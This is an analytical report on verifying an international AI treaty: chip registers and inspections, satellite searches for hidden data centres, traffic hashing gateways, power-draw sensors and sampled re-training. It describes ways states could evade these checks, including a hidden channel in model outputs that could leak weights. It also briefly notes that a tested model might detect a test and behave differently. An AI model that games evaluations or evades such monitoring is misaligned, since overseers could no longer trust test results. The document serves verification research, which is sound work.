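Under the nuclear system, states have accepted openly unequal duties. Japan, South Korea and most EU countries must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The United States, China, the UK and France, as recognised nuclear-weapon states, accept them only on civilian material or sites they have offered. The same division in AI would exempt the United States and China, which build most frontier models, from mandatory inspection. Japan and South Korea would open their data centres to inspectors without learning anything about the models they have most reason to fear.

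Equal rules for all six would be fairer, but the British and Japanese governments would give up few frontier secrets and gain access to many. The United States might ask for something in return, or for a quota based on how many sites each state has. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets such a quota for its less dangerous plants. Each year, a state must accept at most three inspections plus one for every 20 sites it has declared, up to a maximum of 20 inspections. Under that formula, a country with 40 large AI data centres would receive at most five visits a year, and one with two would receive at most three. The country with two might well object that inspectors could visit both of its sites every year but only five of the other country's 40.

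## Finding and counting AI chips

In the least intrusive form of AI inspection, inspectors would ask a state only where its AI chips are and how many it has. They would check the answer by comparing records from the factory, the seller and the data centre.

### From the factory to the data centre

The count can start at the factory because few companies make advanced chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the Taiwanese company TSMC's share of the most advanced logic chips at around 90%. The paper is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt work on superhuman AI. AI chips also need fast memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce, according to Koopmanschap and Barten.

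Other plants then add the memory, package and test the chip, and build it into a server. Some buyers get chips directly from a designer such as Nvidia, and others from server makers such as Dell and Lenovo. The rest buy through a few large distributors, which mostly sell to a much larger number of small resellers.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes that an auditor follow a random sample of chips along this route, comparing the export licence and invoice with shipping documents, transport logs and the receiving warehouse's records. The paper is about American export controls, but Avellar and Grunewald think the same methods could help to monitor an international agreement. They rate document checks as weak on their own, because a smuggler can forge papers and the trail is often impractical to follow once a foreign reseller owns the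 chips.

An agreement would add a second set of records, from the chips' owners. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, each state would register its chip clusters within 120 days, giving the location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers of the chips. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Inspectors could then compare what a state should have with what it has declared:

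missing chips = chips made + imports − exports − chips destroyed − chips declared

Suppose a state makes no AI chips. It has imported 500,000, exported 20,000 and destroyed 5,000, so it should have 475,000, but it declares only 465,000. The missing 10,000 might be in a warehouse or in a secret data centre. Serial numbers would help inspectors trace them by showing which chips are missing and who last had them. They would also reveal when two sites had declared the same chip, which could otherwise hide a missing one in the totals.

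A chipmaker could also hide working chips by reporting them as faulty. If a plant made a million chips and claimed that 5% had failed when only 4% had, it could hide 10,000 working chips. The draft therefore counts faulty chips as working until their owner has destroyed them under supervision.

### A visit to a declared site

Avellar and Grunewald divide an on-site inspection into four steps, beginning with a review of documents. Before the visit, the company sends the inspectors its export licence, a statement of what the chips are for, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks and the logs of arriving shipments. It also names the staff who will accompany the inspectors.

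At the site, the inspectors compare the number of chips with the list and read the serial numbers of a random sample. As evidence, they then take photographs that record the time and place, and save the matching inventory records. The final report lists the chips they checked, any discrepancies and the company's explanations, and recommends whether to investigate further.

Inspectors can check a small sample if they only need to notice a large loss. By the formula for sampling plutonium containers, checking about 30 chips at a site that declares 10,000 gives a 95% chance of discovering that 1,000 are missing. They would have to check about 1,700 to have the same chance of discovering that 16 are missing.

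These figures assume that inspectors can tell a real chip from a fake. In a smuggling case that American prosecutors brought in 2026, the defendants allegedly used non-working copies of servers, with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers, to fool inspectors after the real machines had gone to China. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to verify the identity of the staff they meet, test whether the equipment works, and look for signs of tampering on the labels. A stronger test is to have a running chip identify itself with a secret key stored inside it. But the host would have to leave its machines on and let inspectors communicate with them, which it may accept less readily than a label check.

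The host could also move chips from one site to the next ahead of the inspectors. Scher and Thiergart suggest cameras and controls at the exits of each data centre, so that a count stays valid after the inspectors leave. Otherwise the inspectors would have to visit several sites on the same day, as auditors do when they count cash.

### Checking a chip's location from a distance

Inspectors can check some chips without visiting the data centre. Avellar and Grunewald propose sending owners surprise requests for chips with particular serial numbers. The owner would have 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office, and a late or missing chip would lead to further investigation. The disruption would be small, because data centres already replace failed chips. Staff at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in the United States replaced about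 0.45% of a group of 1,056 Nvidia chips each year. A Chinese company would probably not send its chips to an American embassy, so a mutual agreement would need a laboratory that both sides accept.

A running chip can also show roughly where it is by answering a signal from a server at a known location. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip delay allows at most 100 km between the server and the chip. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is no more than 500 km away and cannot be in China.

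Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a system for checking chips' locations would cost under $1 million for the chips' software and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the servers. Nvidia is developing such a system. The Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks on exported chips, passed the US House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026.

The method has several weaknesses. Ordinary internet traffic is slower than the physical limit, so a realistic test must allow extra time, which an owner with a fast private line could use to make a distant chip seem close. Anyone who took over one of the servers could falsify the measurements. A thief who extracted a chip's secret key could have another chip answer in its place, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that today's chips could protect their keys from the most capable states. The method also does not work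 on a chip in a warehouse or a lorry. Beijing would also object if Nvidia ran the servers, since that would give an American company the locations of China's chips.

Live video is another substitute for a visit. The auditor tells the staff which racks to open and asks them to hold up a code to show that the video is not a recording. Avellar and Grunewald consider this less reliable than an in-person inspection, partly because AI can now generate convincing video in real time.

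### Looking for undeclared sites

All of these checks start from a record, but to find an undeclared data centre, a state must search for physical traces or for people who know about it. Epoch AI searches satellite images for cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations. If it cannot find a site that way, it searches permits and other documents for an address. Images from different dates show when the owner cleared the land, put on the roofs and finished the building.

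These sources can also be used to estimate the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* describes a site in Nebraska with about 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 MW of power for its computers. The estimate combines satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment, regulatory filings and data on the chips available. Epoch lists Google DeepMind as the user but marks this as speculative, even though Google owns the chips and the site is in the United States.

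An open search is also easier when owners talk publicly about their data centres. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch's reasoning about Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis that belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI. Epoch concluded that 110,000 Nvidia chips were running there, partly because the gas turbines that power the site looked connected and partly because of Musk's earlier posts. A government hiding a data centre would not post about it or publish its permits.

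Electricity use is harder to hide. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. But cryptocurrency mines and some factories have the same steady demand, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published study of how often a search based on power use would mistake other computing for AI training. The records also belong to electricity companies, and a government that was hiding a site would be unlikely to order them to share the figures, though satellites can detect the site's heat without that government's permission.

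Procurement records can show that chips are missing even when nobody knows where to look. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, 1.12 million were in China and 3.36 million had other owners, some of them small but known companies. They think further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on the size of a secret cluster, but also enough for a hundred clusters of 10,000 chips.

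Informants may know what the records leave out. Scher and colleagues suggest interviewing AI researchers, data-centre operators, cooling technicians and hardware sellers. A large secret site needs many such people, one of whom may talk. Interviews are less useful for finding small sites, which need fewer people and which satellites also struggle to find.

### How small a site can outsiders find?

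Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them. The main clue is the cooling, because a site of this size fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers or chillers. Among American commercial buildings, 43% of those above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre container.

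The figure of 10,000 rests on a single analysis, a data-centre classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. The classifier found every site above 10 MW in its sample. It missed all the smaller ones, but there were only four of these and the largest was 3.2 MW, so the real detection limit could be well below 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that the analysis does not establish the smallest site that outsiders could find, and that intelligence agencies may do better than open research.

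Scher and colleagues' more serious reservation is that a state could hide its data centres on purpose. They cannot rule out secret sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. A government could put the chips in an old aluminium smelter, which already has a large power supply, so they suggest that inspectors might have to visit every smelter.

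Whether a limit of 10,000 is good enough depends on what those chips can do in the time before someone finds them. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s perform about 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second. They would reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The same calculation gives the times for other clusters and larger or smaller runs:

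| H100-equivalents | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Time to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Time to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Appearance from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | Very large power supply and cooling |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days | Cooling towers or large chillers |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years | Chillers like those of a hospital |
| 100 | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years | A container with ordinary air conditioning |
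| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years | Nothing distinctive |

If the agreed limit were 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a search that reliably found sites with 10,000 chips would leave a cheater with only smaller clusters, each of which would take more than 290 days to reach the limit. That might be acceptable if the cheater could not combine them. But Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with about 5,000 chips each may be able to jointly carry out one large training run. Ten sites that were each hard to tell apart from a hospital could then do the work of one conspicuous data center. Scher and Thiergart would therefore put more effort into tracking chips from the factory than into searching for buildings.

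### Registering clusters of 16 chips

The MIRI draft agreement would start with the United States and China, and other states would join later. It would require any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared and monitored facility. That limit is far below the size a satellite could detect. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares a cluster of 16 with the equipment of a well-funded university laboratory. The chips in such a cluster cost around $500,000 in 2025.

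MIRI chose such a low number because the draft would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold. Under the table's assumptions, 16 chips would need about five years to reach that limit. Scher and colleagues estimate two years because they assume 50% utilisation and a less precise number format that lets an H100 work twice as fast. In either case, few people would attempt a run that long on unmonitored chips.

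The draft also bans further training of existing models above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, but a group could break this rule with chips that it did not have to register. Sixteen chips would reach that total in about six months, or in 73 days on the draft's own assumptions. The draft would let its technical body lower the registration limit, for example to 8 H100-equivalents, but smaller clusters would be harder to find.

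Scher and colleagues think that clusters of 10,000 chips would be relatively easy to find, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. The treaty text gives states 120 days to locate every cluster above the limit, but an appendix allows two years for those with between 16 and 100 chips. Each country's own police and regulators, who can demand sales records and raid warehouses, would do most of the searching. This could work against a private company, but if the government itself were hiding the chips, the other side would be relying on that same government to find them.

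A state could also try to comply technically with the rules by dividing 10,000 chips into 625 lots of 16. The draft tries to prevent this by treating chips as one cluster if they share a building, have a fast enough connection or work together on a job. Inspectors could easily check the first condition, but to check the other two they would need to know how the chips were connected and what jobs they were running.

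The draft acknowledges that governments do not currently have the will to adopt it, and that it would give up the American lead in AI. It justifies this by predicting that superhuman AI will cause human extinction unless someone first finds a way to control it. A government mainly worried about hackers or novice bioweapons makers would have little reason to count the chips in every university laboratory, and could settle for a limit closer to what satellites can find.

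### Chips that the records miss

Companies in Taiwan, the United States and perhaps several other countries hold records of each new Nvidia chip, but there may be no records outside China of a chip that China designs, makes and installs at home. Scher and colleagues would count such chips, and they list Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a cluster of 384 chips, among the systems that a state would have to register. To check the register, American inspectors would need access to Chinese chip factories and their records of how many chips were faulty.

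A company that wants to buy more Nvidia chips has a reason to admit American inspectors, because Washington can refuse its next export licence. This threat is weaker against Chinese companies that can buy from Huawei instead. As China makes more of its own chips, a reliable count will depend more on Beijing's consent.

Chips already in use are another problem, since no government tracked them all when they were bought. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even the lower figure would be enough for ten clusters of 10,000 chips. Their owners would be reluctant to declare them, and so would the Chinese government if it did not want to help Washington close the smuggling routes. The draft suggests paying owners to hand over their chips or move them into monitored facilities. An agreement could also include an amnesty for chips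 declared by a certain date, though American prosecutors might object.

Companies can rent chips in other countries, so a chip's location does not always show which country benefits from it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that the Chinese company Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider in December 2025 for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. A B200 is a little over twice as fast as an H100, so these chips could perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about three months. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models in data centres in Southeast Asia. Such deals were legal when the Carnegie Endowment described them in May 2026, but the American controls of 16 November now cover chips in data centres abroad.

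A count limited to the United States and China would miss Tencent's rented chips. If Japan took part, they would appear on the Japanese register, and a reader might credit Japan with computing power that a Chinese company was using. To prevent this, the register would need to name the main customers as well as the owner. Avellar and Grunewald suggest auditing how much capacity cloud providers supply to each customer, but nobody yet does this to enforce export controls. Such audits would also reveal more sensitive information than a count, because providers treat their customer lists as commercial secrets.

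### Falling limits

Fewer chips will be needed to train a dangerous model as developers learn to train with less computation. Suppose that a dangerous ability takes 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP today and that the requirement halves every year. After three years, 1,250 H100s could train a model with that ability in 29 days, and their site could be mistaken for a hospital. An agreement that kept its limit at 10,000 chips would not cover that site. If the states lowered the limit, they would have to register many more owners and search many more buildings.

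Better hardware has a similar effect, because satellites detect power and cooling equipment, not FLOP. The Omaha data centre now uses about 1.2 kW for each H100-equivalent. Epoch AI expects it to have 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028, or about 0.44 kW each. A 10 MW site would hold about 8,400 H100-equivalents at the current ratio and about 23,000 at the 2028 ratio. An outsider who could still find every site above 10 MW could therefore miss clusters with almost three times as much computing power as now.

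Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the other parts of an agreement do. Inspectors can monitor a declared chip however low the limit is, and factories for advanced chips will probably remain few and conspicuous for some years. If inspectors recorded every new chip from the factory onwards, they would need to search only for chips that already existed when the agreement began. Those chips would become less useful as they aged, which is a good reason to start the factory records early, even before the states agree on a limit.

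### What a count can prove

Scher and Thiergart judge that states could set up a register of AI chip owners and locations, and send inspectors to check it, in less than a year. The inspectors would need lists, cameras and permission to enter, but no new kind of chip. A count alone can also rule out some large training runs. If a state has 5,000 H100-equivalents and no others are hidden, it cannot complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in a year.

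The United States and China have far more chips than that, so a count would prove much less about them. Inspectors would record the same serial numbers whether the chips had served customers or trained a model. A power meter would not be enough to tell which, because it cannot distinguish AI training from work such as climate simulation, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out. The same paper finds that the methods a treaty would need most, such as chips that measure their own computation, are also the least developed.

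A chip that is switched off cannot be training a model, so the MIRI draft includes shutdown as a last resort. If inspectors could not verify what a facility's chips were doing, the owner would have to turn them off, and the inspectors would check that they stayed off. Companies that use those chips to serve paying customers would want another way to prove what they were running.

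## Checking what declared chips have computed

To keep its chips running, a company would have to convince inspectors that the chips had done only the work it declared. It could do this by showing inspectors its weights, training data, code and customers' messages, but no frontier developer would show these to a foreign government. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the ideal check as one that proves a state is following the rules while keeping both sides' most important secrets safe. It points out that a method that is reasonable for road-traffic statistics may be impractical for state secrets or the Coca-Cola formula.

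Most proposals therefore have a machine examine the secret material and give the inspectors only the result, so both sides have to trust the machine.

### Six layers

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into four questions. Did the declared work happen as described? Do the resulting models have the properties the rules require, such as a low enough score on a safety test? Did the known data centres do any undeclared work? Are there hidden data centres? Chip counts and searches address the last question, and the other three concern workloads. The paper proposes six layers of checks that would apply only to the use of thousands of chips for several months, so smaller users would not be checked.

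| Layer | How it would work | What it could catch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Chips log traces of their activity for confidential analysis | Work that differs from the declaration, in the greatest detail | Each side may distrust the chips' supplier |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data that passes between chips | Traffic that does not fit the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware around the chips |
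| Analogue sensors | Meters estimate total computing, and a trusted cluster repeats part of the declared work | False declarations and unexplained computing | Unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Any violation, including hidden sites | Depends on who knows and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Any violation, through inconsistent answers | People may lie successfully |
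| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Any violation | Third parties can't easily confirm the findings |

A full version of each layer could verify compliance by itself, but Baker and colleagues still want several because each has different faults. If three layers each have a 30% chance of missing a violation and fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. But if all three rely on the same chip's record of its own work, and someone has tampered with that chip, the chance stays at 30%.

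This matters a great deal between the United States and China. Chinese officials would distrust a security feature designed by Nvidia, and American officials would distrust one designed by Huawei. A power meter or an informant does not depend on either company. However, the layers are only "largely" independent, because the network taps and the analogue sensors both need a trusted cluster to analyse their data. A flaw in that cluster could defeat both.

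The design comes from a review of earlier research and 18 expert interviews. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, but they expect that a state could get round the three technical layers until much more research is done.

### Recording a cluster's traffic

Several of these checks use a cryptographic commitment, which commits a developer to one record of its work without revealing it. The developer runs the record through a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short number, typically 256 bits long. The same data always gives the same number, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody can feasibly work out the data from the number, or find other data that gives the same number. The inspectors keep the number and the developer keeps the record. If the inspectors later ask for the record, the developer has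 to produce exactly the same data, or the number will not match. A match proves that the developer has not changed the record since committing to it, but the record may have been false from the start.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* applies this to everything that enters or leaves a cluster. The aim is to make hidden work useless by preventing its results from leaving. The process has six steps:

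1. Inspectors make sure that every data link between the cluster and the outside world passes through a gateway device.
2. The gateway overwrites those parts of each data packet's address label that a sender could use for a hidden message. Where it needs random numbers, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two, so neither side controls the result.
3. It holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because their timing could also carry a message.
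4. It computes a hash of the contents of each group of packets and sends only the hash to the inspectors, who record when it arrived.
5. Glass splitters in the optical fibre give each side a copy of the other's signals. The host can confirm that nothing except hashes reaches the inspectors, and the inspectors can confirm that the host has not altered the hashes.
6. The host stores the contents. Later, the inspectors pick hashes at random, and the host sends the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the work and compares the results.

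The splitters are there because neither side can be sure what is inside a complicated chip. A survey cited in the paper concluded that no single technique for checking chip design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable opponent. A splitter only divides a beam of light, so it is much easier to trust.

The host might worry that inspectors could work out the hashed data by guessing. If a hash covered a single token from a vocabulary of 200,000, an inspector could compute all 200,000 possible hashes and look for a match. The paper therefore recommends sending at least ten tokens in each message or computing each hash over many messages, so that there are too many possibilities to search.

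The storage looks affordable. The paper's worst case is a cluster of 100,000 chips that sends out 200 million tokens a second, at about 200 bytes each. The host would have to store 40 gigabytes a second, or about 1.26 billion gigabytes a year. Ordinary hard disks to hold this would cost roughly €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. Compression and more efficient messages could reduce the amount of data by several orders of magnitude.

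The researchers had not built the gateway when they published the design at a conference in July 2026, so it has no measured error rate. Their Python simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, roughly 8,000 times too slow for the cluster in their example. Much faster versions look feasible, because other engineers have built similar filters that run at 100 gigabits per second, and stock exchanges use taps of this kind to monitor trades. The researchers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

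The largest remaining gap is that the model's answers can carry hidden information. A repeated computation may differ slightly from the original for innocent reasons, so inspectors have to tolerate small differences. The paper estimates that these could hide about 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 chips working at full capacity, this adds up to about 40 megabits per second, enough to move a one-terabyte model out of the building in under three days. That rate assumes the worst case, in which the host controls every answer, but it is far too high for a treaty meant to keep a forbidden model from leaving.

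The design also assumes that data can leave the cluster only through the gateway, so someone would have to monitor the whole building. It blocks the removal of results but does not directly prevent forbidden work inside the cluster. The paper concentrates on clusters that answer customers' requests and leaves traffic between chips, which matters more in training, to later work.

### Repeating a random sample

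Inspectors can check a training run in a similar way. The developer saves snapshots of the weights at regular intervals and commits to them, along with the code and the order of the training data. The inspectors randomly choose some of the segments between snapshots. For each one, a trusted computer starts from the earlier snapshot, repeats the declared training, and compares the result with the later snapshot.

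As with the random warhead counts under New START, each check adds to the chance of catching a violation. If a share f of the segments is false and the inspectors repeat n of them, the chance of finding at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>

If 1% of segments are false (f = 1%) and inspectors repeat 300 segments chosen at random (n = 300), the chance of finding at least one false segment is 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95%. In a run of 10,000 segments, the inspectors would have to repeat only 3% of the computation. To have the same chance when only 0.1% of segments are false, they would have to repeat about 3,000.

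The number of segments inspectors must repeat hardly depends on the length of the run, but small violations take far more checking than large ones, as with missing chips. If only one of 10,000 segments were false, inspectors would have to repeat 9,500 for a 95% chance of finding it. In a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, each of those segments would contain 10<sup>22</sup> operations. If 1% of the segments were false, they would contain 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the whole training limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

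The formula holds only if the developer commits to its records before the inspectors choose which segments to check, and cannot predict their choice. It also covers only recorded work. If the cluster did unrecorded work, all 300 segments could still match and the inspectors would not detect it. Scher and Thiergart therefore combine sampling with "compute accounting", in which the data centre uses a verified register to show that too few chip-hours remain for a violation.

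Results that vary between runs also weaken the method. Computers round fractions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and chips working in parallel do not always add in the same order. According to *OVIG* (2026), this makes exact repetition difficult in training systems tuned for speed. *OVIG* proposes comparing gradients, the corrections that training makes to the weights, and accepting differences no larger than those between honest runs on different hardware.

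Any such tolerance can hide some false segments. If repeating a false segment exposed it only half the time, the chance of detection in the example would fall from 95% to 1 − 0.995<sup>300</sup>, or about 78%. A tolerance that was too strict would flag honest segments. If it flagged one in 1,000, a sample of 300 honest segments would produce at least one false accusation about 26% of the time.

Developers can reduce the variation. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* reports that many systems already give identical answers if the hardware, the software and the number of requests processed together stay the same. In April 2026, DeepSeek published software that does this for a large commercial model, reportedly with little loss of speed. DeepSeek probably did this for its own engineering reasons, but its models should now be easier for a foreign inspector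 to check.

Even a perfect match proves only that the declared program produced the declared result. Baker and colleagues say that detecting code and data designed to mislead such checks is an open problem.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, tested a related method on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. The method combines quick fingerprints of a model's behaviour with occasional repeats of the training, and they report that it adds little work for the trainer. It can also establish whether particular data was part of the training, which would help to enforce a ban on, say, certain data about pathogens. But they designed it for scientists who want to check each other's papers, and a state would have far more money and motive to deceive.

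### What electricity use can reveal

A sensor outside the chip could help to find work that is missing from the records. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much computation a perfectly accurate power meter could miss because the energy used per operation varies. In the paper's measurements on an Nvidia A100 chip, it varied about 25-fold, mostly with the number format. Even within one common format, it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule).

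Inspectors have to accept any total that honest work could have used, so the energy readings alone allow for hidden work of up to

[(r<sub>high</sub> − r<sub>low</sub>) × D + E] / r<sub>hidden</sub>

Here D is the number of declared operations, r<sub>high</sub> and r<sub>low</sub> are the most and least energy one of them can use, E is the uncertainty about the energy the chip uses for everything else, and r<sub>hidden</sub> is the least energy a hidden operation can use. With r<sub>hidden</sub> at 0.51 picojoules, the first term allows about two hidden operations for every declared one. The chip's speed sets a second limit, because hidden operations also take time.

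Taking both limits together, Kimpson, Baker and Graham found that the meter could, in the worst case, miss hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because a chip runs faster in some formats than in the declared one. This is a theoretical ceiling, but in a test the researchers hid work equal to 41% of capacity while matching the energy use of a run with no hidden work.

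If the inspectors can also repeat the declared work and measure its energy use, the ceiling falls to 34%, provided they know the chip's clock speed. No method for establishing that speed is ready for use, and repeating the work hardly helps without it. With further assumptions about the kind of work a cheat would hide and the state of the chip, the ceiling falls to 5.9%. At a site with 100,000 H100s, that share, if it applied, would still leave room for almost 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations a year. Kimpson and colleagues measured only one type of chip and did not extend their calculation to a whole data centre, where the operator could divide the work among many chips.

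Fast changes in a chip's current reveal more about its work than total energy use does, because training and answering requests load the chip in different rhythms. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used five-second recordings of 17 open models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy, even for model families absent from its examples. But it caught only 48% to 88% of cases involving one kind of disguise that was also absent from its examples, until the researchers added a second test.

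In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead recorded what permitted work looked like on one Nvidia H200 chip and set software to flag anything else, so the software needed no examples of cheating. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary requests, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

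The chip produced one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 100,000 chips with separate sensors would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. The chip was idle for most of the test and answered requests for only about half an hour, which is too short to rule out six false alarms an hour during busy periods. An alarm means that the chip did something undeclared, which might be forbidden training or a harmless scientific calculation. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry but does not establish guilt.

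The method depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. If the recording leaves out declared work, the system will usually raise constant alarms, so inspectors will know something is wrong. If the operator has corrupted the recording, the system can miss real training. Kimpson advises inspectors to witness the recording, spread it over several days, and test the system regularly with known examples of training. His model had 168 million weights and ran on one chip, whereas a commercial data centre runs many models under changing demand and would have to record them all.

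### Devices inside and outside the chip

A monitor inside the chip can detect much more than an outside sensor. Nvidia's H100 has counters for operations, memory use and data transfers, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes them as the weakest option against a determined opponent, because Nvidia designed them for finding faults and software can access them. One proposed alternative would spread 10,000 small security blocks across the chip. Each would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would take up less than 1% of an H100. Another would put a separate processor beside the AI chip, in a tamper-resistant enclosure, to monitor all instructions and data going in and out. Its effect on speed is unknown.

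This second idea, known as FlexHEG, falls between the two categories. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* treats it as a form of on-chip metering, while Baker and colleagues cite it as an example of an off-chip tap. The distinction matters for an agreement because a device that technicians can attach to existing chips could be in use years before a new generation of chips. It could also come from a supplier that both sides had examined, whereas almost nobody outside Nvidia can inspect the inside of an Nvidia chip.

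Baker and colleagues think that features inside chips could eventually give the smallest margin of error, but that external devices are the best way to make existing hardware verifiable. For an agreement between rivals in the next few years, external devices seem better, even though they detect less, because neither government would want to replace its chips with ones the other had approved. Beijing would be particularly suspicious of a monitor that could also switch chips off, and Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

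Scher and Thiergart favour a simpler external measure for sites that only answer requests. Chips would have fast connections within groups of, for example, 128, but only a slow connection outside them. The slow connection would be fast enough for text but too slow for the gradients that chips constantly exchange during large training runs. Inspectors could check the connections without seeing any code. A company that had declared a large training run could not use this method, because the run would need fast connections between groups.

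### A data centre that both sides trust

Repeating work samples and examining committed records both require a place where secret data can be used to answer a foreign government's questions. Harack and colleagues propose installing narrow-purpose verification devices in ordinary data centres and building a separate data centre that both sides have verified. The separate centre would run privacy-preserving computations. For instance, a developer could send it encrypted weights, and it would release only the result of a program that both sides had approved.

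Such a facility could also address the problem of secret safety tests. A Chinese developer could commit to the weights of a new model, and the facility could test them on an American institute's unpublished questions about pathogens without either government seeing the other's secrets. Inspectors could then compare hashes to confirm that the model in use was the one tested. This would not help if the model had detected the test and behaved differently.

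Scher and Thiergart note that Nvidia's chips already offer "confidential computing", a protected mode that could restrict them to approved code and keep the data hidden from both parties. But their doubts about the security of today's chips apply here too, and they call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". The facility would also be a very attractive target for spies, since it would handle several countries' most valuable models. Developers might prefer a facility at each of their own sites, guarded by both sides, so that their weights never had to leave.

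In their five-year estimate for data-centre rules, Harack and colleagues assumed that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that a treaty may have to cover that work. They were less hopeful about detecting AI emergencies, which they rated as "maybe" verifiable after the same five years, and about weapons, where they expected verification to remain limited. The promise to keep humans involved in military decisions, which Bessent reported in November, is therefore among the hardest to verify. Harack has since argued in *AI Verification* (2026) that new tools could make AI rules credible without requiring states or companies to expose their secrets.

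### How soon the methods could be ready

| Method | Evidence so far | Published estimate | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording cluster traffic | Design and a slow simulation | A few months for a demonstration device | Hidden information in answers; other ways out of the building |
| Current sensors | Tests on single chips | None | Whole clusters and varied work |
| Repeating training samples | Tests on small models | None for frontier models | Varying results; no trusted facility |
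| FlexHEG | Designs | Under two years for one version | Unknown effect on speed |
| Metering inside chips | Existing counters, not secure | 18 months to 4 years, then 4 years to spread | Distrust of suppliers |
| Complete system for data centres | Design | Five years of serious effort | Needs devices and a trusted data centre |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different work. Scher and Thiergart estimate two years for designing and testing one version of FlexHEG, which technicians could then add to existing chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates five and a half to eight years, including the time new chips would need to replace old ones. Harack and colleagues' estimate falls between the two, and their plan relies on new devices in data centres rather than a new generation of AI chips.

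Researchers also disagree about how much security is enough. Scher and Thiergart worry about states that could defeat all but the strongest protection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that the devices need only reveal tampering, as the IAEA's seals do, not make it impossible. That standard is sensible if inspectors can visit soon after a device shows damage and the agreement treats unexplained damage as a violation. It is less reassuring if one hidden training run could give a state a lasting advantage before inspectors arrived.

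All the estimates for technical methods assume that somebody pays for the work and that it starts soon. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that by the time the devices are ready, the production of advanced chips may no longer be concentrated in a few companies, which would make it harder to ensure that every new chip carried one.

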